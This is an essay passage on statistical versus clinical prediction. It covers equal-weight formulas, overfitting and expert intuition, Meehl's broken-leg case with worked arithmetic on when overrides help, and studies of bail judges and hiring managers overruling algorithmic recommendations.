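The random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better than either in every row. So the judges' weights contained little useful information beyond the direction of each cue. The judge in the fourth row was the committee that had admitted the students, and its figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. But the same pattern appears where the samples are larger.

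Weights matter so little because weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree with one another. If two cues, *X* and *Y*, are unrelated, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate 0.80, even though they give the cues opposite priorities. If the cues correlate 0.5, as grades and test scores might, the sums correlate 0.93. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum, because weights near the best ones predict almost as well as the best. The agreement depends on giving each cue the right sign, and it weakens if the cues are negatively related.

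Equal weights also came close to fitted weights in the row for psychosis and neurosis, when they were used in Goldberg's formula. That formula adds three scores and subtracts two, and at 0.44 it nearly matched the fitted equation. Equal weights on all 11 scores did much worse, so the choice of scores and their signs seems to have mattered more than the exact weights.

Adding up cues can predict an outcome well even when the outcome isn't a simple sum of them. In the ellipse experiment, researchers calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and shade in pairs and adding the products, so the effect of each feature depended on the others. After practicing with feedback, people made estimates that correlated 0.84 with the true values. The best linear equation, which can't represent such interactions, correlated 0.97. Addition gave a close approximation because a higher value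 of any feature raised the total. An expert can therefore be right that the cues interact and still predict less accurately than a formula that leaves the interactions out.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and recording the right cues but bad at combining them, especially if the cues come in different units. He and Corrigan wrote that the whole trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know ..." Suppose one applicant to graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that a higher grade average can make up for a lower test score, but few know how much higher it has to be. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded a set of features and then rated overall severity. Their ratings had practically no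 correlation with how long the patients lived, but an equation that used the doctors' own codes did predict survival.

He knew of one published case in which judges beat the equations that imitated them. Forty-three bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their equations classified 72% correctly. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled those ratios, 72% of the equations beat the officers they imitated. He did this after the results were known, so it is less convincing than a prediction would have been. But the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than the officers' average.

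### Fitting the noise

Using as many cues as possible risks overfitting, which means adjusting a rule to accidents in the cases that produced it. Past cases contain some patterns that will recur and others that arose by chance. A rule with many adjustable parts can match both, so it fits the old cases well but predicts new ones poorly.

If a researcher fits a linear equation with *k* useless cues to *n* cases, chance alone will make it account for, on average, *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation in outcomes. With 20 useless cues and 101 students, that share is 20%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45, but the cues would predict nothing about next year's students. The equation for the men in Sarbin's study of college grades had a real correlation of the same size.

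The data sets that Dawes used show this on a smaller scale. For first-year graduate grades, with 10 cues and 90 students, the best-fitting equation correlated 0.69 with the grades used to build it and 0.57 in cross-validation. Equal weights, which were not fitted to the data, reached 0.60. For the psychiatric patients, with 11 cues and 861 cases, the fitted equation correlated 0.46 both with the data used to build it and in cross-validation. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for every cue before they will beat equal ones. This is a rough guide, because the number needed also depends on how the cues relate to one another and how predictable the outcome is.

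Someone who knows a few cases in depth, by contrast, has far more details than cases. Suppose a counselor remembers six students well, three of whom dropped out, and can describe each by 40 yes-or-no traits. Suppose also that each trait is found in half of all students and is unrelated to dropping out or to the other traits. The chance that any one trait perfectly separates the three who left from the three who stayed is 1 in 32, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does is about 72%. The counselor will therefore probably find a trait that fits all six students but doesn't help predict who else will drop out.

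Nobody has shown that clinicians go wrong this way, but Karelaia and Hogarth's data are at least consistent with extra cues making judgment worse. The match between the judges' weights and the right weights (*G*) averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more than three.

Elaborate formulas can also overfit. A complicated equation derived from 50 patients may well do worse than the doctor, so overfitting is a reason to prefer rules that have few parts or are built from very large samples.

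### Experience without useful feedback

A person could in principle overcome all of this with practice. Some experts do, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out which ones in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. They were surprised to find that they agreed about most things.

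Kahneman and Klein regard skilled intuition as recognition: a cue in the situation brings back something from memory that supplies the answer. This requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. The regularity can be statistical, as in poker, where a skilled player makes better bets but doesn't win every hand.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula built from the existing literature would have missed this case-specific knowledge.

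Kahneman and Klein take their example occupations from a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they are skilled at only some of their tasks. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud.

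Many of Meehl's comparisons involved occupations whose members predict badly and often never learn how their forecasts turned out. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, add that those who do find out may misremember what they predicted unless they kept careful records. Feedback can also mislead when a forecast affects the outcome. Dawes describes a waiter who decides that certain customers will tip badly, gives them less attention, and gets a small tip. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them.

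People's confidence in their judgments is no guide to their skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt strongly that he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate he met.

Telling people how their forecasts turned out may not be enough to improve their judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that it helped, but people did improve when they were told how the cues related to the outcome. Clinicians would learn how accurate they are from the tally of hits and misses that Grove and Meehl recommended, but they might not become more accurate. Learning experiments averaged only about 100 practice trials, however, so we can't infer from them what years of prompt feedback would do for an emergency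 doctor.

I trust Kahneman and Klein's two conditions less as a way of telling regular environments from irregular ones. In Tetlock's study, statistical models did far better than the political experts, so there were some regularities to find. Kahneman and Klein nevertheless conclude from the experts' failure that long-range political forecasting is impossible. A formula can pick up a weak pattern from thousands of cases, while a person who sees a few dozen cases, months apart, may have no realistic chance of noticing it.

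### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

Some outcomes depend heavily on events that nobody can foresee. Dawes and colleagues give the example of the old friends a parolee happens to meet in his first few days out of prison. They report that the best statistical models in most of these studies reached correlations of only 0.3 or 0.4, accounting for 9% to 16% of the variation.

One of their studies followed people released on parole in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, about a quarter of whom failed within a year. An interviewer had rated each prisoner's prospects, and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with these failures. A formula with three items (the type of offense, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the past year) had a correlation of 0.22, which is better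 but still accounts for less than 5% of the variation. The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers, since the people they judged the worst risks mostly stayed in prison, but the board released 85% of the prisoners.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether richer data and better algorithms would improve predictions. It used a survey of more than 4,000 families with children born in large American cities around 2000. As Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams received thousands of facts about each family, from the child's birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The best entries accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They predicted only slightly better than a simple equation with four predictors.

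Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families in depth to learn what the survey data had missed. What they learned helped explain how the children's lives had gone, but some of it concerned events after the period the data covered, which no forecaster could have used. They concluded that we should expect predictions to be poor in many tasks of this kind, even with large data sets and complex algorithms.

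The interviewers also had an advantage over a forecaster, because the outcomes had already happened. Dawes and colleagues argue that explaining an outcome is much easier than predicting it. Someone who learns that a girl's grades collapsed after her parents separated has found a plausible cause, but they haven't met all the girls whose parents separated and whose grades held up. In hindsight, the separation seems to lead straight to the collapse, even though separations lead to many different outcomes. The interviews are therefore good evidence about why forecasts fail, but much weaker evidence about how well an interviewer would have predicted the outcomes.

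When outcomes are hard to predict, everyone makes mistakes, but a person who keeps looking for a pattern makes more. Suppose 70% of parolees succeed and nothing in the files shows which ones. A clerk who predicts success every time will be right 70% of the time. A psychiatrist who follows hunches and predicts success for 70% of the parolees will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

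People also tend to make forecasts that are too extreme for the evidence. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to guess the college grade average of a student named Julie, who could read fluently at age four. Most people guess an average as impressive as her early reading. If early reading correlated 0.3 with college grades, the forecast for a child two standard deviations above average in reading should be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in grades. A regression equation makes this adjustment automatically. Such exaggeration may help explain why doctors did worse than prognostic models on calibration but not on discrimination.

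### Does scoring by averages settle the contest?

Recht offers a more general explanation that doesn't depend on any weakness in human judgment. He argues that once everyone agrees to score forecasts by their average accuracy, the statistical rule is the best method almost by definition.

His argument starts by sorting people into groups with identical inputs. Anyone who uses only those inputs has no basis for treating two members of a group differently, so each group gets one forecast, *p*. Let *q* be the share of the group for whom the event happens. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecast scores (1 − *p*)² for each person in that share and *p*² for everyone else. The group's average is

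*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast. The squared term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the group's outcome rate, which an actuarial table tries to estimate. If 30% of a group violate parole, a forecast of 0.30 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25. Inconsistency also worsens the score. A judge who says 0.10 for half the group and 0.50 for the other half, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, scores 0.25. The choice of measure thus determines the best procedure, which Recht calls "metrical determinism".

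The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that the best forecast is a function of the inputs, and a person could follow that function as well as a formula could. To explain why people don't, we still need the inconsistency, the overfitting and the poor feedback. Also, *q* is the rate in the cases being forecast, which nobody knows yet, so the actuary has to use the rate in past cases and assume that it will hold.

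If the violation rate in the group rises from 30% to 50%, the old forecast of 0.30 scores 0.29. Anyone who notices the change and moves the forecast to between 0.30 and 0.70 will do better than the table. Recht points out that an analyst can update the rule with the same information, and Dawes and colleagues add that models can be updated from feedback at least as well as people can. But updating a rule takes effort. Technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly, while medical risk scores, according to Recht, may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. A new rate also takes time to show up in the records, and until then someone who understands why it changed may forecast better than the rule.

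The argument also depends on the short list of outcomes in Meehl's question, because without one there is nothing to count. A clinician can't use a table to identify an illness or a treatment that nobody put on the list.

The most important assumption is that the inputs are fixed. Suppose a parole officer knows something that isn't in the table and can use it to split the group with a 30% violation rate into two halves, one with a 10% rate and the other with a 50% rate. If the officer forecasts 0.10 and 0.50 for these halves, the average score is 0.17, clearly better than the table's 0.21. The same two forecasts scored 0.25 when the judge assigned them for irrelevant reasons. Extra knowledge can therefore improve the average score, but only if the judge uses it correctly often enough to outweigh the mistakes. Grove's finding on extra data suggests that most clinicians were not dividing their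 cases as well as this officer.

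## The broken-leg case: when a single fact should overrule the formula

In Meehl's best-known example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the movies, and it gives a certain professor a 0.90 chance of going tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then abandon the 0.90 estimate. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare, decisive fact that the rule doesn't use makes the rule's forecast plainly wrong. The right response is an override, which replaces the rule's output with a person's own judgment.

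Meehl told the broken-leg story in his 1954 book and again in his 1957 paper, "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" In Grove and Meehl's version, the formula gives the professor a 0.84 chance of going to see a film, but the professor is in a hip cast. The hip cast answers the objection that people on crutches do sometimes go to see films.

### Why the equation leaves out broken legs

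Broken legs are too rare to get into the equation. Suppose one person in 2,000 has a leg in a cast on a given evening. A sociologist who studies 750 people then has a 69% chance of meeting nobody in a cast, in which case there is no data for estimating a weight. If one or two did turn up, the weight would depend entirely on what they happened to do that night. A bigger sample would help with broken legs, but other facts would still be too rare to include.

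We can use the fact anyway because a broken leg is one of many injuries that stop people from moving about, and going to the movies is one of many activities that require moving about. We may have no records of film-loving professors with broken legs, but we have a great deal of experience with the broader reference class of badly injured people who would otherwise have gone out. Grove and Meehl stress that this experience is universal and has no special connection with the movies. So even here, the person who overrules the equation is relying on past cases, as Hill said doctors do.

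### What sets the broken leg apart

Clinicians often cite the broken leg to defend their own exceptions to a formula. Meehl's 1957 paper lists four features of the example that the usual clinical override lacks, and contrasts the professor with a patient called Jones. A formula predicts that Jones will do well in psychotherapy, but a clinician thinks Jones has a problem with mother-figures and wants to change the forecast. To fill in the story, suppose the clinician inferred this from what Jones saw in a set of ink blots, and expects him to fall out with a motherly therapist.

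| Feature | The professor's broken leg | Jones's problem with mother-figures |
|---|---|---|
| Objective fact | Anyone can see the cast | One clinician's interpretation, which another may reject |
| Near-perfect link to the outcome | People with a leg in a hip cast almost never go to the movies | Jones may have the problem and still do well |
| No interaction with other factors | The cast keeps keen and reluctant filmgoers at home alike | The effect depends on the therapist, and on whatever else keeps Jones in treatment |
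| No doubtful theory needed | Common experience is enough | The forecast needs a theory of unconscious conflict and of what ink blots reveal |

These weaknesses add up. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Jones has the problem, and that patients fail 60% of the time if they have it and 25% of the time if they don't. His overall risk of failure is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 46%. The clinician is probably right that Jones has the problem, and probably right about what it would lead to, but the best forecast is still that Jones will do well.

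Grove and Meehl say that parole boards, therapists and deans' committees are usually unsure both of the special fact and of how strongly it affects the outcome. Near-certainty occurs in psychology, but mostly when nobody needs a forecast. Their example is predicting that someone who repeatedly scores 75 on IQ tests, and whose everyday life also shows an intellectual disability, will not earn a doctorate in theoretical physics. Meehl accepted, though, that a strong enough theory could support a forecast without any record of similar cases, as physics did for the first atomic bomb.

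### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a rule predicts success for 1,000 patients, and 750 of them succeed. A clinician overrules it for 100 of the patients, predicting that they will fail. If 60 of those 100 fail, the clinician has corrected 60 of the rule's mistakes and spoiled 40 of its correct forecasts, so the number of correct forecasts rises from 750 to 770. If only 30 fail, the clinician has corrected 30 mistakes and spoiled 70 correct forecasts, and the number falls to 710.

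In general, if the clinician overrides *n* forecasts and a share *f* of those patients fail, the number of correct forecasts is

750 + *nf* − *n*(1 − *f*) = 750 + *n*(2*f* − 1).

The last term is positive only when *f* is above one half, so overrides have to be right more than 50% of the time to improve the total, however accurate the rule is.

The rule's accuracy does determine how hard it is to reach 50%. Only 25% of these patients fail, so a clinician who chose 100 of them at random would be right about 25 and reduce the number of correct predictions to 700. To break even, the clinician must choose a group that fails at twice the overall rate. If the rule were right 95% of the time, the group would have to fail at ten times the overall rate.

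If the formula's 75% chance of success is correct for Jones, a new fact justifies changing the forecast from success to failure only if it is more than three times as common among patients who fail as among patients who succeed. For the professor, whose probability of going out is 0.90, the fact must be more than nine times as common among people who stay home as among people who go out. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but it is hard to believe that anything in an ink-blot test would.

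The 75% rate also limits how many overrides a clinician can make and still do better than the rule. Only 250 patients fail, so a clinician who made 500 overrides would gain nothing even by catching every failure, because the other 250 overrides would be wrong. A clinician who could catch 150 of the failures would have to make fewer than 300 overrides to improve on the rule. If the rule were right 95% of the time, even a clinician who caught every failure would have to make fewer than 100. A clinician who thinks most patients are exceptions to a fairly good rule must therefore be wrong about many of them.

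This arithmetic treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. If missing a suicide is nine times as bad as admitting a patient to hospital unnecessarily, then anyone whose risk is above 10% should be admitted. That justifies lowering the rule's cutoff for every patient, but it doesn't justify overruling the rule for a particular one.

### Good overrides hidden among bad disagreements

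Grove and Meehl apply the same arithmetic to clinicians in general. When a clinician and a rule agree about a case, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their hit rates comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would have higher hit rates than the rules. In the comparative studies they usually don't, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' overrides tend to be wrong.

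That is a little too strong. Nearly half of the studies in Grove's review were ties, and when two sets of yes-or-no forecasts are equally accurate, each must be right in half of the cases where they disagree.

Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument. Clinicians sometimes disagree with a formula because they have noticed something special, but often they have just weighted the same facts badly or inconsistently. These ordinary disagreements may hide some good overrides.

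Suppose our clinician disagrees with the rule on 200 of the 1,000 patients. In 20 of these cases the reason is a striking fact about the patient, and the clinician is right in 16 of them. The other 180 disagreements come from careless weighting, and the clinician is right in 72 of them.

| Policy | Correct forecasts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Follow the rule every time | 750 |
| Follow the clinician every time | 726 |
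| Follow the clinician, but forbid overrides based on special facts | 714 |
| Follow the rule except in the 20 special cases | 762 |

If a study compared only the totals, the rule would beat the clinician 750 to 726, even though the clinician was good at spotting exceptions. Forbidding the special overrides would make the clinician's results worse, because the careless weighting would remain. In this example it would be best to follow the rule and allow a few well-chosen exceptions. Grove and Meehl recommend teaching clinicians to do this, with a high threshold for overruling the equation, if research shows that such overrides improve predictions. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few experiments that had let people adjust a rule's output, the adjusted forecasts were worse than the rule's own.

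One of Robyn Dawes's experiences at the University of Oregon suggests why special facts so often fail to justify overruling the formula. He and his colleagues describe how the psychology department screened applicants to its graduate program by grades and test scores. In one year's data, such a screen would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the admissions committee went on to reject, and none of those it accepted. The next year, Dawes told the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screen, but he also sent it anyone below the cutoff who seemed to have a particular strength not reflected in their grades and scores. The committee didn't notice, and it rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission.

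For every applicant below the cutoff with some special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. A talent that seems to justify an exception when we read one file may be fairly common among all the applicants. This evidence covers only how the committee rated these people, not how they would have done as students.

### Keeping score of the exceptions

A clinician who wants to defend overriding the formula for Jones might look in the files for similar patients. Suppose there are three, and two of them failed. If patients like Jones really fail 60% of the time, at least two of three will fail about 65% of the time. But if they fail at the ordinary rate of 25%, this will still happen about 16% of the time. Even three failures out of three would not show that the override was justified, because a true failure rate of 40%, too low to justify an override, produces that result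 about 6% of the time. The clinician can also choose what counts as "similar" after looking at the files, which makes a striking coincidence easier to find.

If the files contained hundreds of patients like Jones, a statistician could add the special fact to the formula, and nobody would need to override it. Clinicians therefore want to make exceptions in the situations where they have the least evidence about such exceptions.

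Clinicians can reply that a probability can be something besides a frequency. Inductive probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conclusion. A jury can find the evidence against a defendant overwhelming without a table of how often similar defendants were guilty. A clinician may likewise claim that everything known about Jones, taken together, makes failure likely, even if there has never been another patient like him. The broken-leg case shows that such reasoning can be sound. But nobody has a working method for calculating inductive probabilities in cases like Jones's, so two clinicians can read the same evidence and be equally sure of different numbers.

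Meehl's answer was to log the overrides. Each time clinicians want to overrule the formula, they write down their own forecast and how confident they are in it, and somebody later checks what happened. This works even if Jones is unique, because the log covers every patient clinicians call an exception. In the last paragraph of his 1954 book, which Recht quotes, Meehl imagines a clinician who protests, "This time I'm surer." Meehl advises ignoring him if his guesses when he feels surer still do worse than the table.

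A clinician's overrides are "worse than the table" only if they are less accurate than the table on the same cases. If the overrides are right 60% of the time, the table was right in only 40% of those cases, so overriding it improved accuracy even if the table is right 75% of the time overall.

An imaginary log of 200 overrides shows why it is worth recording confidence:

| Clinician's stated confidence | Overrides | Right | Effect on the number of correct forecasts |
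|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 | 42 | −16 |
| 70% to 90% | 60 | 29 | −2 |
| Above 90% | 40 | 34 | +28 |

Together, these overrides add 10 correct forecasts, but the most confident ones alone would add 28. This clinician is overconfident, since forecasts made with more than 90% confidence come true only 85% of the time. The confidence ratings are still useful because they separate the good overrides from the bad. A clinic that adopted the 90% threshold would need to check it on later overrides, because it chose the number after seeing the results.

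Such a log needs many entries to distinguish skill from luck. Someone who overrides by tossing a coin has a 38% chance of being right at least six times out of 10, but only a 3% chance of being right at least 60 times out of 100. If special facts come up a few times a year, one clinician may need decades to build a convincing record, so a clinic would probably have to pool the overrides of its whole staff. The pooled record would show whether the staff's overrides are worth following, but not which clinicians are good at them.

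Some overrides also destroy the evidence of whether they were right. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians predicted violence on a psychiatric ward. The clinicians' defenders could argue that staff took precautions with the patients they thought dangerous, so some correct predictions looked like false alarms. Dawes and colleagues object that critics offer such explanations without data. Still, anyone who keeps a log on such a ward will face this problem.

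They would rather improve the formula than overrule it. If clinicians believe that a fact matters, they can code it for every patient and check the records to see whether it predicts anything. They can do the same with an overall impression, such as how much an interviewer liked someone. This works well for facts that come up regularly, but it can't provide a weight for a fact that has never come up before. A clinic could still add a single item recording whether the clinician considers the patient an exception, which would put Meehl's log inside the formula.

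### "Very, very seldom"

Meehl concluded in a 1957 paper that when our judgment conflicts with a formula, we should use our heads if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". Life insurers appear to be at least as strict. According to Grove and Meehl, if the company's doctor examines an applicant and makes a recommendation that contradicts a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the actuaries.

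The objection to this rule that Grove and Meehl take most seriously is that rare facts may be common when taken together. If 1,000 different facts could each overturn a forecast, and each occurs independently in one case out of 10,000, about 9.5% of cases will contain at least one, which is far too many to ignore. They answer that clinicians who could recognize so many exceptions would have beaten the formulas in the comparative studies. But the losses from careless overrides can offset the gains from good ones in the totals, so those studies can't show that the exceptions are few or that nobody can spot them.

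The objection is strongest for facts that resemble the broken leg. A parolee in a coma will not commit a burglary, and a student who has died will not get a degree, whatever the equation predicts. For facts like Jones's problem with mother-figures, the large number of possible warning signs is a reason for more caution. A clinician with a list of 100 unrelated signs, each present in 3% of patients and none predictive, will find at least one in about 95% of the files.

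## What happens when people are allowed to overrule an algorithm

Many courts and companies now give their staff an algorithm's recommendation and let them reject it, which has produced much of the evidence on overrides that Grove and Meehl lacked in 1996. In the most informative study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

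A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, much as Burgess did for parolees. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detaining anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

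The judge sees the scores, the recommendation and some facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and a court officer's notes. Economists call these facts private information. They give the judge only limited knowledge of the defendant, because judges usually decide from the written report, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes. Even so, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

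### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A judge who rejects a recommendation may think the algorithm's risk estimate is wrong, or may just be more lenient than the people who set the cutoff. To separate these motives, Angelova and her colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared that judge with a rule that releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who follows the scores but prefers a different cutoff will do exactly as well as this rule, while one who ranks defendants differently will do better or worse, depending on which ranking is more accurate.

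However, the judge will have jailed some of the 80 people the rule would release, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if they had been free. Without a way around this selection problem, we can learn almost nothing from the data. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

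The court's rota makes it possible to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges take turns on shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees much the same mix of defendants, but some judges release just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. If one judge released everybody with a score below some cutoff, that judge's cases would show how often such defendants misbehave when free, and the figure would also apply to similar defendants whom stricter judges jailed.

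Where no judge released everybody, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or getting arrested again) among the people that judge released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, where it reaches a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for the 84.5% whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Repeating this for other cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

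This method assumes that the line continues in the same direction, but it usually doesn't have to continue far, because many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants. The researchers also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### How the judges compared with the algorithm

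In the main analysis of the 2023 working paper, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate. About 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. In the abstract of the later *Review of Economic Studies* version, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures and describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

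Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. The people they released were, if anything, slightly riskier than defendants in general, which is why releasing defendants by lottery could do better.

The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40% or close to 100%. The 90% estimate is more precise, with a standard error of six points. The method behind it assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve, which will always have some good judges in its tail, but a method without that assumption gives a similar figure of 92%. The evidence that most judges fall short is therefore stronger than the evidence that a few excel. Those few also beat only a fairly crude points system. A machine-learning algorithm that used the same inputs outperformed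 95% of judges.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A study of 758,027 release decisions in New York City, summarized by ScienceBlog, estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. That is a minimum, so it doesn't conflict with the 90%. In a working paper described by the Harvard Gazette (2024), Kosuke Imai and his co-authors compared one judge's bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations about cash bail and found that the algorithm alone did worse. A study of one judge can't show how common poor algorithms or good judges are.

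### Were the judges trying to do something else?

Decision-makers rarely care only about accurate prediction. A judge might accept a little more misconduct to treat racial groups more equally, for example, and it would be unfair to call that a forecasting error. Bail is a good setting for testing this objection because the law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Similar comparisons are much harder to interpret in sentencing or admissions, where decision-makers may legitimately pursue several goals at once.

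Judges may still have aims that the law doesn't allow, so Angelova and her colleagues checked several possibilities.

| What a judge might care about | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing serious crime more than missed court dates | Weight each type of misconduct by its cost to society | 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
| Racial fairness | Compare release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct risk | About a third of judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer |
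| Leniency toward particular groups | Repeat the analysis by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge | At least 74% of judges did worse in every group |

The checks can't account for every motive. A judge who released parents of young children out of sympathy might still look like a bad forecaster. But a judge who chose people for reasons unrelated to risk would do about as well as a lottery. To do worse, a judge has to favor people who are riskier than average, so motives unrelated to risk are a poor explanation for the judges who did worse than the lottery.

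Judges respond to pressures besides risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterward, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where courts already used risk scores when the state introduced explicit recommendations. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps by reducing the blame if the defendant gets into trouble. Some decisions to override or follow a recommendation may therefore depend more on blame than on anyone's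 forecast.

### What the better judges knew

To find out why judges differed, Angelova and her colleagues put those with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm in a "low-skill" group and the rest in a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group includes judges who were hard to classify, so it isn't the same as the 10% who did better than the algorithm. The high-skill group's average misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above. Both gaps may be exaggerated, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges and to compare the groups.

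The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on its inputs. The researchers built models that predicted each group's release decisions from those inputs. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they were making good use of information the algorithm didn't have.

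The low-skill judges seem to have paid attention to the wrong extra facts. They were less likely than the high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicts misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose files noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although these factors do predict misconduct.

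Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require money for bail, while the low-skill judges said they gave more weight to demographics, especially race. With so few judges, these differences are only suggestive.

Dramatic events also misled the low-skill judges. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate barely moved after such cases. These cases are almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. Across all the judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for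 white defendants. The extra detentions had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate among the people released.

Better forecasting may not explain all of the high-skill judges' success. They were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without being better at telling who is dangerous. The comparison with the algorithm can't separate the effect of these conditions from the effect of better forecasting.

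### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem, since the median worker left after only 99 days. Introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed by about 25%.

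Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, and those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's digest of an early draft of the study, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate went with a 5% shorter stay. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something important about an applicant, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

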